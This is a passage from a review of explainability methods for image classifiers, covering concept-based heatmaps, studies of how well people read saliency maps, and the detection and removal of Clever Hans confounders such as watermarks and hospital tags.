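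The method also helped to find a confounder. A network that recognised a photograph of a safe had relied partly on a watermark, and the example photographs for the channels involved showed written characters. Achtibat and colleagues looked for other classes in which one of these channels was relevant, and found similar watermarks, some of them hard to see, in photographs of mops, screws and can openers. They also switched off the 20 most relevant channels for the watermark one after another, and concluded that these channels contributed to the answer but did not determine it.

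They tested the explanations on people without special training, 25 for each of five methods. One of two networks had learned to rely on a thick black border around the photograph, and participants had to decide from the explanations whether the border influenced the prediction. With CRP and example photographs, they recognised the border's influence in 89 per cent of the cases where it had any, and correctly ruled it out in 73 per cent of the others. With the next best method, Grad-CAM, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent for both. Participants nevertheless rated the CRP explanations as the least clear.

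This is better evidence than a survey of which explanations people like, because the answers could be right or wrong. But the participants already knew about the border, which is easy to name and always in the same place. The study doesn't show that they would have discovered an unknown confounder or distinguished two properties in the same region. The need to distinguish such properties was the main reason for moving to concepts.

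### Automatic names

A large network has thousands of channels, too many for people to inspect one by one. SemanticLens (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this work. For each component, such as a channel, it collects the pieces of images that activate it most and passes them to a model such as CLIP. Such models are trained on captioned images to place pictures and words in a shared coordinate space, so that a picture of a ruler lies near the word "ruler". The average position of the pieces represents the component. An analyst can then search a skin-cancer classifier for components near "ruler", label every component with the closest words, and use relevance scores to see which components a prediction depended on.

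CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) names a unit by scoring how well each word on a list fits each of many pictures, then picking the word whose scores best match the unit's activity. MAIA (2024) uses a language model to propose a description of a unit, test it on pictures the model generates or edits, and revise it. MAIA's approach is more convincing in principle because a wrong description can fail the test.

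### How far the names can be trusted

Many channels have more than one meaning. The channel that Achtibat and colleagues linked to watermarks also helped the network to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. The label "written characters" fits this channel in photographs of safes but not in photographs of pumas. Switching the channel off to stop the network from relying on watermarks could also make the network worse at recognising pumas. If Gorton and Lewis are right about superposition, we should expect channels to be shared in this way, because the network has more features than units to hold them.

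Averaging examples with different meanings can produce a meaning that none of them has. Suppose half of a channel's examples show lettering, represented by (1, 0), and half show whiskers, represented by (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), points in the same direction as a word at (0.7, 0.7), which might be "scratches". An automatic label would then describe neither group. SemanticLens has a measure that flags components whose examples have diverging meanings, but someone still has to name those components.

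Some concepts have no name. If a channel responds to a faint pattern that is common in photographs of dogs, the photographs in which it is most relevant will show dogs, and both an analyst and CLIP would label it "dog". The examples therefore have the same problem as the original heatmap, because the viewer recognises something sensible and assumes that the network used it.

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names they give channels depend on a subjective reading of the examples. A channel whose examples are eight photographs of red birds could be named "red", "bird" or "feathers". An analyst can test a name by using it to predict how the channel will respond to new photographs, including red cars and grey birds. Without such a test, an analyst who expects the network to use plumage can easily find a channel that seems to confirm it.

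CRP also inherits the weaknesses of LRP's backward rules. In the small network, the heatmap for h₂ is (4, −2) under the basic rule but (2, 0) under the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Because heatmaps converge under the alpha-beta rule in deep networks, two different channels near the output could have almost the same heatmap. The rule also affects which example photographs are chosen, because CRP ranks them by relevance. Switching a channel off and measuring the change in output checks the channel's importance without relying on the rule, but does not check its heatmap or name.

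When people cannot read the inputs, the examples are waveforms or spectra instead of photographs. Achtibat and colleagues also applied CRP to time series, and they argue that examples can communicate a concept as long as the data can be visualised. That seems too optimistic for most readers, since eight unfamiliar traces are no easier to name than one. Changing the units to frequencies or playing the examples as sound may help, and records about the examples may help more. If all eight heart traces came from the same hospital, an analyst would have good reason to suspect the recording equipment, even without understanding the traces.

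## How well non-experts read heatmaps

A network correctly detected a train in a photograph, and the heatmap showed red lines along the rails beneath it. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails. The same network wrongly detected a train in another photograph, where the heatmap showed red on edges that looked like rails. Someone who had understood the first heatmap could have predicted this mistake.

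### From colours to a prediction

To make that prediction, a reader has to take five steps:

- decode the colours, knowing that red marks evidence for "train" and blue marks evidence against it;
- group the coloured pixels into a few lines;
- name the lines as rails;
- infer a rule, such as "this network reports a train when it finds rails";
- use the rule to predict what the network will do with a new photograph, perhaps of an empty track.

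To interpret a heatmap, readers need to know which method produced it, because the same red stands for a contribution to the score in an LRP map and for a slope in a gradient map. They also need to know which question the map is meant to answer, and may assume the wrong one if nobody states it. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, give the example of a map that highlights a husky's fur. The fur may explain why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but it is irrelevant to why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

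A reader can group the pixels of a photograph with little more than eyesight, but needs knowledge of the domain to name the result. Inferring a rule requires both. Rails, gravel and parallel lines would all fit the first heatmap, so the reader needs several heatmaps and some idea of which explanations are plausible. To predict the model's output for the new photograph, the reader must find the feature in it and judge how much that feature affects the score. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a heatmap does not show how far the score would fall if a feature were missing.

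People usually cannot group or name what a heatmap highlights in a waveform, and they can fail to apply a rule to a new waveform even if someone gives them the rule. For example, someone who knew that the network of Vielhaben and colleagues answered "zero" to recordings with planted noise might still not spot that noise in a new waveform.

### Liking, trusting and predicting

Many studies ask people which explanation they like. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You*, had online workers compare explanations for images, text, audio and sensor data such as heart traces. The workers preferred explanation by example, which shows similar inputs from the training data, in every domain except judging whether a text was positive or negative, where they preferred the words marked by LIME. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025)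 found that medical professionals preferred saliency maps to counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would get a different answer. The professionals said the maps corresponded more clearly to how they read heart traces. The two results are compatible because the groups differed and chose between different explanations, but neither result shows that anyone understood a model.

Other studies measure trust. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM heatmap for the network's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. They accepted 72.4 per cent of the right answers and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. *HIVE* concludes that explanations create trust even in wrong answers. The study had no comparison group without heatmaps,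 so some of this trust may reflect a general tendency to agree. But the gap of five points shows that the heatmaps did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were not a much better measure. Across the studies, these ratings averaged 3.8 after the task, just below "good", and fell to 3.5 once people had seen their results. Several participants said they had done worse than expected, and none said they had done better. Even so, participants wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 to 10.9 per cent more accurate, depending on the risk involved, before they would choose it over one with explanations.

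People can like or trust an explanation for reasons unrelated to the model, such as colours that fall neatly on the bird. Predicting the model's output is a better test of understanding, because researchers can check the prediction against that output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) hide the heatmaps during the test, because a method that coloured every "wolf" red and every "husky" blue would reveal the answers without teaching participants anything. Where participants might recognise the animals, the researchers also ensure that the network misclassifies half of the photographs, so that people cannot predict its answers just by naming the animal.

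A good score still shows understanding only for the kind of input in the test. Someone who believes a network detects white areas, when it actually detects snow, will do well until the test includes a white beach.

### LRP maps of cats and horses

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested LRP heatmaps on 64 people with a technical background. Each participant saw seven photographs in a task about cats and seven in a task about horses, and predicted whether a network would report the animal. The screen also showed 12 similar photographs from the training data as examples. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in the other three. Half of the participants saw heatmaps for the examples, but nobody saw one for the test photograph. Each correct prediction earned 50 pence.

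Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the network's answers correctly, against 55.1 per cent for those without. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one photograph in 14. The heatmaps did not make people more confident, and showing the network's class scores had no significant effect on their predictions.

Both groups overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases when it was right in 42.9 per cent. They correctly predicted its answer 79.4 per cent of the time when it correctly found the animal, 46.9 per cent when it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7 per cent when it missed one. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent. Participants could not have known this, but it means that a score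 of 60.7 per cent is weak evidence of understanding.

The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9 per cent of these were features a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6 per cent without. People without heatmaps more often mentioned colour and background. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that heatmaps may distract people from properties of the whole image, such as contrast and lighting, which cannot be highlighted in one place. The heatmaps of missed animals were also nearly empty, so they showed little of what the network had failed to find.

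A different rule might have produced more helpful heatmaps. The researchers used α = 2 and β = 1, and Sixt and colleagues found that with these settings, among others, a network's later layers lose their influence on the heatmap. On the other hand, no group saw meaningless heatmaps, so some of the improvement may have come from participants looking at the examples more carefully.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

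Colin and colleagues included that control. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. Participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs, and did this three times. Some saw no heatmaps, some saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods, and the control group saw maps that did not depend on the network and only marked visually conspicuous areas.

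In the first of three tasks, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that cannot be told apart by shape. In the third, it often confused two kinds of fox. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the third round.

| Heatmap during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
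| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

The researchers measure usefulness by dividing accuracy with heatmaps by accuracy without them. For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, the ratio is 84.1/62.9, or about 1.34. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly on that task, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly on leaves. No method helped on foxes.

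These results are more favourable to heatmaps than those of Alqaraawi and colleagues, at least on the first task. That task was easy, with only two classes and a background that anyone can name. The leaf task is more informative because the participants were not botanists. They may not have had words for a leaf's veins and edges, but they could see them and look for them on the next leaf. But the improvement was modest, and people predicted most answers correctly without any heatmap.

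Colin and colleagues looked into why heatmaps failed on foxes. The methods did about as well in deletion tests on this task as on the others, so unfaithful heatmaps were not the explanation. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods that did best in deletion tests were the least useful to people. The complexity of the heatmaps, measured by how well they compressed as image files, did not explain the failure either.

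The similarity of the highlighted areas fitted the results better, as heatmaps helped less when these areas looked more alike in the two classes. Highlighting the ear, for example, is not much help if both foxes have similar ears. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. The network was wrong about half of the fox photographs, so there may have been no simple rule to learn.

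If the explanation is right, heatmaps should help little with inputs that people cannot read, because most people cannot see any relevant difference between the highlighted parts of two waveforms.

### Finding the reddest map

Kim and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to isolating the first step, decoding the colours. They used BagNet, an image classifier that scores small patches of a photograph for each class, adds up the scores and chooses the class with the highest total. The heatmap is faithful because it displays the scores that determine the network's choice. Participants saw four heatmaps of one bird, each for a different class, and had to say which class the network had chosen. They only needed to find the map with the most red and the least blue.

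They succeeded in 50.4 per cent of cases when the network identified the bird correctly and in 30.0 per cent when it did not. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Kim and colleagues think that the maps for the leading classes looked too similar. Adding up colours by eye is also hard. Suppose that one map has two patches with a score of 5 and eight with a score of 0, for a total of 10. A map with ten patches scoring 1.5 each has a higher total, 15, but its red is paler. Printing the totals would have solved this problem, but it would not have shown people which features the network uses to identify a bird.

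With Grad-CAM, participants identified the class the network had chosen in 69.2 per cent of cases when it was right and 53.6 per cent when it was wrong. When asked to choose the correct class instead, they succeeded in 71.2 and 26.4 per cent of cases respectively. The heatmaps were therefore almost no help in finding the correct class when the network was wrong.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable results. This criticism is fair for some of HIVE's ratings, particularly those for models that compare parts of images, but it does not apply to these multiple-choice results.

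### Judging whether the network is right

In another common test, people see the network's answer and decide whether to accept it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 lay people, using photographs of everyday things and of dog breeds. The network had misclassified about two thirds of the photographs, and half of those contained adversarial changes. Everyone saw the network's confidence score, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

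| Shown with the confidence score | Everyday things | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the areas of a photograph that best preserve the network's confidence. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with it than with the confidence score alone. They also did worse when shown the similar photographs.

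The map of the most conspicuous object was about as useful as Grad-CAM, even though it came from a separate program that did not use the network being explained. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, heatmaps did appear to help with everyday things. Accuracy rose from 84.8 per cent with the confidence score alone to as much as 88.8 per cent with a heatmap. But people may have found the object faster and then used their own knowledge of what a lorikeet looks like, so the higher accuracy does not show that they learned anything about the network.

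### Recognising the highlighted parts

*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, tested whether people can recognise what a photograph shows from only the areas that a heatmap selects. Participants read a word such as "lighthouse", then saw a photograph with all but 5 per cent blacked out, and decided whether the two matched. The visible part was either where other people had looked, what other people had outlined as relevant, or what Grad-CAM or XRAI had scored highest. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions with clear edges, because people find scattered pixels hard to read.

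In the second experiment, which had 24 participants, every wrong word came from a class similar to the correct one, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table shows the percentage of errors. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the visible part | Objects | Rooms | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| What people outlined | 4.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
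| XRAI | 7.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 |

People recognised most of the parts, regardless of who or what had chosen them. By contrast, participants in Carter and colleagues' study could rarely name the object in a photograph from 5 per cent of its pixels. The tasks are not directly comparable, but connected patches of a large photograph clearly preserve much that is lost in scattered pixels of a tiny one.

Neither method was better for every kind of image. Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse and left out the top. In images of rooms, XRAI tended to select single items with clear edges, such as a window or a dark computer screen, which were hard to identify without their surroundings. When 32 participants rated how well each part showed its class, their ratings followed much the same pattern as the errors.

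The experiment covers grouping and naming but not the later steps, since recognising a patch does not reveal what the network used in it.

### Whether a better display would help

These studies mostly compared heatmap methods, not ways of drawing the same scores, so they give only indirect evidence about how to display a heatmap. The closest test of smoothing compares the gradient with SmoothGrad, its averaged version. In the study by Colin and colleagues, SmoothGrad's usefulness over all three rounds was 1.20 on huskies and wolves, against 1.06 for the gradient. On leaves both scored 1.13, and on foxes SmoothGrad scored 0.93 and the gradient 1.00. A less noisy picture therefore seems to help when there is something recognisable to find.

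Some researchers use pilot studies to choose clear heatmaps before the main study. Alqaraawi and colleagues used LRP partly because pilot participants preferred its outlines to LIME's patches. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Both groups therefore got their disappointing results with maps that were already relatively easy to look at.

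Normalisation, which converts scores to a fixed range of colours, can also change what a reader sees. Suppose four parts of an input have scores of 100, 5, 4 and 1. If the strongest colour stands for 100, the last three parts look blank. If it stands for 5 or more, the first two look equally important, although one score is twenty times the other. A printed scale would let the reader see which scores the strongest colour stands for.

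These changes help readers decode a heatmap, but they do not identify the pattern in it. Smoothing can even remove the pattern. In the eight-sample tone, the relevance scores were 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. If the recording is treated as a loop, averaging each run of four neighbouring scores gives 0.5 everywhere. The resulting evenly coloured map is less misleading than the original spotted map, because the tone is present throughout, but nobody could work out the tone's frequency from it.

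Training might help readers decode colours and avoid treating a heatmap as proof that an answer is right, but the studies gave participants little of it. Nguyen and colleagues used five practice questions with feedback, and Colin and colleagues used 15 examples in all. In the husky task, people with Grad-CAM were already well ahead after five examples, at 77.6 per cent against 55.7, and their lead did not grow over the next ten. Fifteen examples are too few to show what longer training could achieve. In the fox task, more practice with the same maps would help only if people could learn to see which detail mattered.

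### Experts and lay readers

Heatmap readers may need expertise in both the method and the domain. Tursun and colleagues argue that a complete explanation often requires knowledge of deep learning and of the particular model. They gave this as their reason for developing an automatic analysis, not as a finding from tests with readers.

There is little direct evidence on either group. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 AI experts and found that three similar training photographs helped them significantly more than Grad-CAM did. Knowing how heatmaps work apparently did not make heatmaps more useful than the photographs, although the group was very small. Alqaraawi and colleagues required participants to have a technical background but did not control for knowledge of machine learning. In the HIVE studies, participants on average rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of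 it and knowing the basics. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a better test would involve people who use these systems, such as bird experts.

*Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining* (2022) proposes such a test with technicians who record heart traces. The test would follow them at work over time and measure how well they do their task and how much they trust the system. A preference among medical professionals, like the one from 2025, cannot replace these measurements.

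Domain experts can name more patterns than other people, but this also makes it easier for them to find a plausible reason for whatever the colours mark. To separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge, researchers would need to compare readers who have both, one, or neither.

### Sounds and other unreadable inputs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs, but Zhang and Lim (2021) tested explanations of a model that recognises emotions in a speaker's voice. Counterfactuals, which were artificial versions of the recording, and cues describing how the voices differed helped participants, but saliency maps did not. This is consistent with people finding it easier to compare two voices than to interpret a coloured recording. But speech is only partly unreadable, since anyone can listen to it, as the participants in the *AudioMNIST* study did.

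The other results for such inputs, from Jeyakumar and colleagues and the 2025 work on heart traces, are about preferences. None of these studies tested whether people who have seen heatmaps of waveforms, mass spectra or unnamed table columns can predict what the model will do with a new input of the same kind.

To find out, researchers could adapt the design of Colin and colleagues, using the network that Vielhaben and colleagues trained with planted noise. One group could study recordings without heatmaps, a second could see relevance over time, and a third could see relevance over frequency. A control group could see the loudness of each recording in the same colours as the heatmaps. Everyone would then predict the network's answers for new recordings, first from waveforms and then from frequency plots. If the third group did well only with the frequency plots, they would have learned the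 rule but been unable to spot the noise in a waveform.

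## Whether heatmaps lead to useful action

People who cannot predict a model's answers from its heatmaps may still be able to do something useful with them, such as removing a watermark from the training photographs.

### What counts as action

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge explanations of models by what people do with them. They call work actionable if its findings about a model lead to decisions people would not otherwise have made. The decisions must also serve a purpose beyond explaining models, such as higher accuracy, greater safety or better-judged trust.

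Orgad and colleagues grade such work on concreteness, meaning how precisely it specifies what to do, and validation, meaning how good the evidence is that doing it helps. A suggestion that heatmaps "could help doctors" scores low on both. Advice to remove a watermark by cropping the bottom 20 rows of pixels from every training photograph is concrete, but it scores high on validation only after someone has cropped the photographs, retrained the model and found fewer errors on new ones. They also want a comparison with simpler methods, because a heatmap adds little if an engineer could have found the watermark by sorting the photographs by source.

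Whether people can act on a heatmap depends on their role. A developer can change the training data, change the model or decide not to release the model. A professional user, such as a radiologist, usually can't change the model but can overrule it. Orgad and colleagues point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active.

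A person affected by a decision can only challenge it or change their own circumstances. Suppose a bank approves loans when 2 × income − debt is at least 5, with both amounts in tens of thousands. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 scores 4, so the bank refuses the loan. With a zero baseline, income has a relevance of 6 and debt has a relevance of −2. These scores are correct, but the applicant needs to know that paying off 10,000 of the debt or earning 5,000 more would be enough. Researchers who study algorithmic recourse look for such changes directly. The main experiments on heatmaps and action concern developers and professional users rather than people affected by decisions.

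### The watermark on the horses

The best-known success of heatmaps is the discovery that a classifier recognised horses by a watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image statistically, and the other was a deep network first trained on a much larger collection. Their average precision on horses (a score out of 100 for ranking the right photographs first) was 80.5 and 81.6 respectively, so the benchmark gave no reason to distrust either.

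In the LRP heatmaps, the network's relevance lay mainly on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's lay on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark. Researchers had used the collection for years, apparently without noticing the watermarks.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they removed the watermark from a picture of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier classified it as a horse.

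Removing and adding the watermark gives much stronger evidence than the heatmap, since Clark and colleagues later found that a watermark can attract relevance even in networks for which it had never predicted the class. These edits also do not depend on any LRP rule. The deep network's relevance did not gather in the same corner, which is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers used different LRP rules for the two models, so part of the contrast could come from the rules.

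When a heatmap shows that a classifier relies on watermarks to recognise horses, a developer can remove the watermarks and retrain it. Lapuschkin and colleagues diagnosed this fault but did not measure how much such a repair would help. The benefit is hard to measure because the test photographs have the same watermarks as the training photographs. Suppose that 20 of 100 horses in the test have a watermark, and that the classifier finds all 20 of these and 64 of the other 80, for an overall score of 84 per cent. If the repaired classifier treats both groups alike, it finds only 16 of the 20, and its score falls to 80 per cent. The benefit would appear only on different photographs, such as cars with watermarks, which the original classifier might mistake for horses.

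### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can inspect every heatmap for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups:

- Compute a heatmap for every photograph of a class.
- Shrink each heatmap to a small grid, such as 20 by 20 squares.
- Link each heatmap to the few others that are most like it.
- Use the links to work out how many groups there are and which heatmaps belong to each.
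- Have a person look at examples from each group and decide whether the model is using a sensible strategy.

For the fourth step, let W be a matrix with a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The number of completely separate groups is then the number of zero eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of a matrix) of

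L = D − W

Suppose four heatmaps have only two regions, the horse and the corner, with scores of (9, 1), (8, 2), (1, 9) and (2, 8). Linking each heatmap to its nearest neighbour joins the first to the second and the third to the fourth. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros show that there are two groups. In real data, a few links usually connect the groups, so the researchers look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

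SpRAy produced four groups for the older classifier's horse photographs. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The last two contained the watermark, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the edges of the others. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the fault. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. This is probably the best argument for heatmaps as a developer's tool, because the accuracy figures had not revealed the fault either.

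The grouping does not require anyone to understand the heatmaps, so it is attractive for inputs that people cannot read. But SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position. In the eight-sample tone, shifting the wave by a quarter of a cycle moved the strong scores to where the blanks had been. SpRAy could therefore put the two recordings in different groups, although the detectors responded to the same frequency. Converting the relevance to frequencies before grouping would avoid this. Someone would still have to decide whether a group represents a fault, but they could consult records instead of the waveforms, for example to check whether all its recordings came from one hospital.

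### Removing the fault

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has hundreds of classes and more than a million photographs, and then corrected the models. They also worked with photographs of faces and skin lesions. Deleting the affected images and retraining throws away useful evidence, and retraining a large model from scratch can be expensive, so they propose two alternatives.

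The first is to add the confounder to training images of every class and continue training. Once the watermark appears on cars and boats as well as horses, it no longer helps the model tell them apart.

The second leaves the trained weights alone and adds a step inside the network that removes the trace of the confounder. It can use a concept activation vector v for the watermark. If v has length 1, a holds the layer's values for one image and z holds the average values for images without the watermark, the corrected values are

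a′ = a − (v · (a − z)) v

In the small network used for LRP, the hidden layer is (3, 1) and the output is h₁ + 2h₂ = 5. Suppose v is (0.8, 0.6), so v · a = 3, and the average for clean images is v · z = 2. The correction subtracts (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (2.2, 0.4), which lowers the output to 3. The correction also removes anything else the network represents in that direction. This is a risk if watermarks share that direction with something useful, just as they shared a channel with a puma's whiskers.

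Anders and colleagues report that their corrections significantly reduced the models' reliance on confounders. This is useful to developers and goes further than the horse study. Whether it also reduces errors depends on what else the model can use and how often the confounder causes wrong predictions in practice.

They are sceptical of another remedy, penalising the network during training for giving the watermark high relevance. Earlier research had shown that people can manipulate a network so that its heatmaps become more or less arbitrary while its predictions stay the same. A developer who trained on heatmaps could therefore repair the heatmap without fixing the fault in the network.

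Models that learn without labels can have the same kind of fault. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses explanations based on LRP and reports that Clever Hans strategies are widespread in such models. Developers often build other systems on top of these models, so a single fault can spread to many applications.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examines models that learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm at anything else. The researchers compared the pixels each model relied on with anomalies marked by hand. Every model relied on the wrong pixels in at least some cases, but their mistakes differed, so combining the models reduced the problem and improved the results. For instance, if one model gives a harmless reflection an alarm score of 0.9 and two others give it 0.1 and 0.2, the average is only 0.4. A developer can combine models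 without finding out what misled each one, so the method should also work for sensor readings that nobody can interpret.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, provide the strongest evidence against using heatmaps to find faults. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

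To create such situations, they trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a confounder (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the same confounder to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how many switched to the marked class. They called a network reliant if more than 85 per cent switched, and clean if fewer than 10 per cent did for any of the confounders.

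For a reliant network, an ideal heatmap of an image with a tag would colour only the tag. The table shows how closely the actual heatmaps of such images resembled this ideal for both reliant and clean networks, measured by structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Hands, reliant network | Hands, clean network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
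| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it to a considerable extent when the network did not. On dogs, the gradient heatmaps of clean networks were closer to the ideal heatmap for a reliant network than the reliant networks' own heatmaps were. An engineer could therefore reject a sound model because of its heatmaps. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. The researchers did not test LRP.

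An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without one. For images of hands without the tag, the similarity between the heatmaps of networks that relied on the tag and those of clean networks was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert the engineer. The lower figures do not fully support this, because they mean that the heatmaps had changed. But the engineer sees only one network's heatmaps, so cannot compare them, and they cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

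*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown confounders. It measures how far the explanations for networks that rely on a confounder diverge from those for clean networks. If they diverge, the explanations contain some information about the fault, but using this information in practice may require a clean network for comparison, and a developer who had one would probably release it instead.

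Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the people had trained a model before. Only one of the two groups was warned about possible confounders. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean, no warning | Reliant, no warning | Clean, warning | Reliant, warning |
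|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had received the warning and saw concept scores clearly rejected the reliant network. Heatmaps had some effect on people who had not been warned, whose median rating for the reliant network was 3 with a heatmap and 4 without any explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hesitant engineer may still release the model. Warned people who saw heatmaps gave the same median ratings, 4 for the clean network and 3 for the reliant one, but their result for the reliant network was not statistically significant.

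The concept scores can only test for a tag that someone has already thought of. All the experiments used images, and Adebayo and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for time series. The blurred background may be the closest comparison for a waveform, because blur is a property of a whole region and has no outline that a heatmap could highlight.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians usually see one heatmap at a time and cannot experiment on the model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

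Participants saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and predictions with a deliberate bias for others, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Roughly half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps over the X-rays. Without a model, participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The next table adds the reported changes to this baseline.

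| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps may have helped a little in both cases, but for the biased model the improvement was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even with heatmaps, clinicians who saw the biased model's predictions did about nine points worse than they had without a model. Ignoring those predictions would have been most useful, but the heatmaps did not lead enough clinicians to do so.

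This result is more troubling than the failures of lay readers, because these participants knew how to read an X-ray. But a heatmap can only mark places in the image. If it coloured the bones, a clinician would have to work out that the model might be using them to estimate the patient's age, and that this made the diagnosis unreliable. The participants judged written cases online rather than their own patients, and clinicians with longer experience of one model might notice its tendencies more easily.

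### Why the results differ

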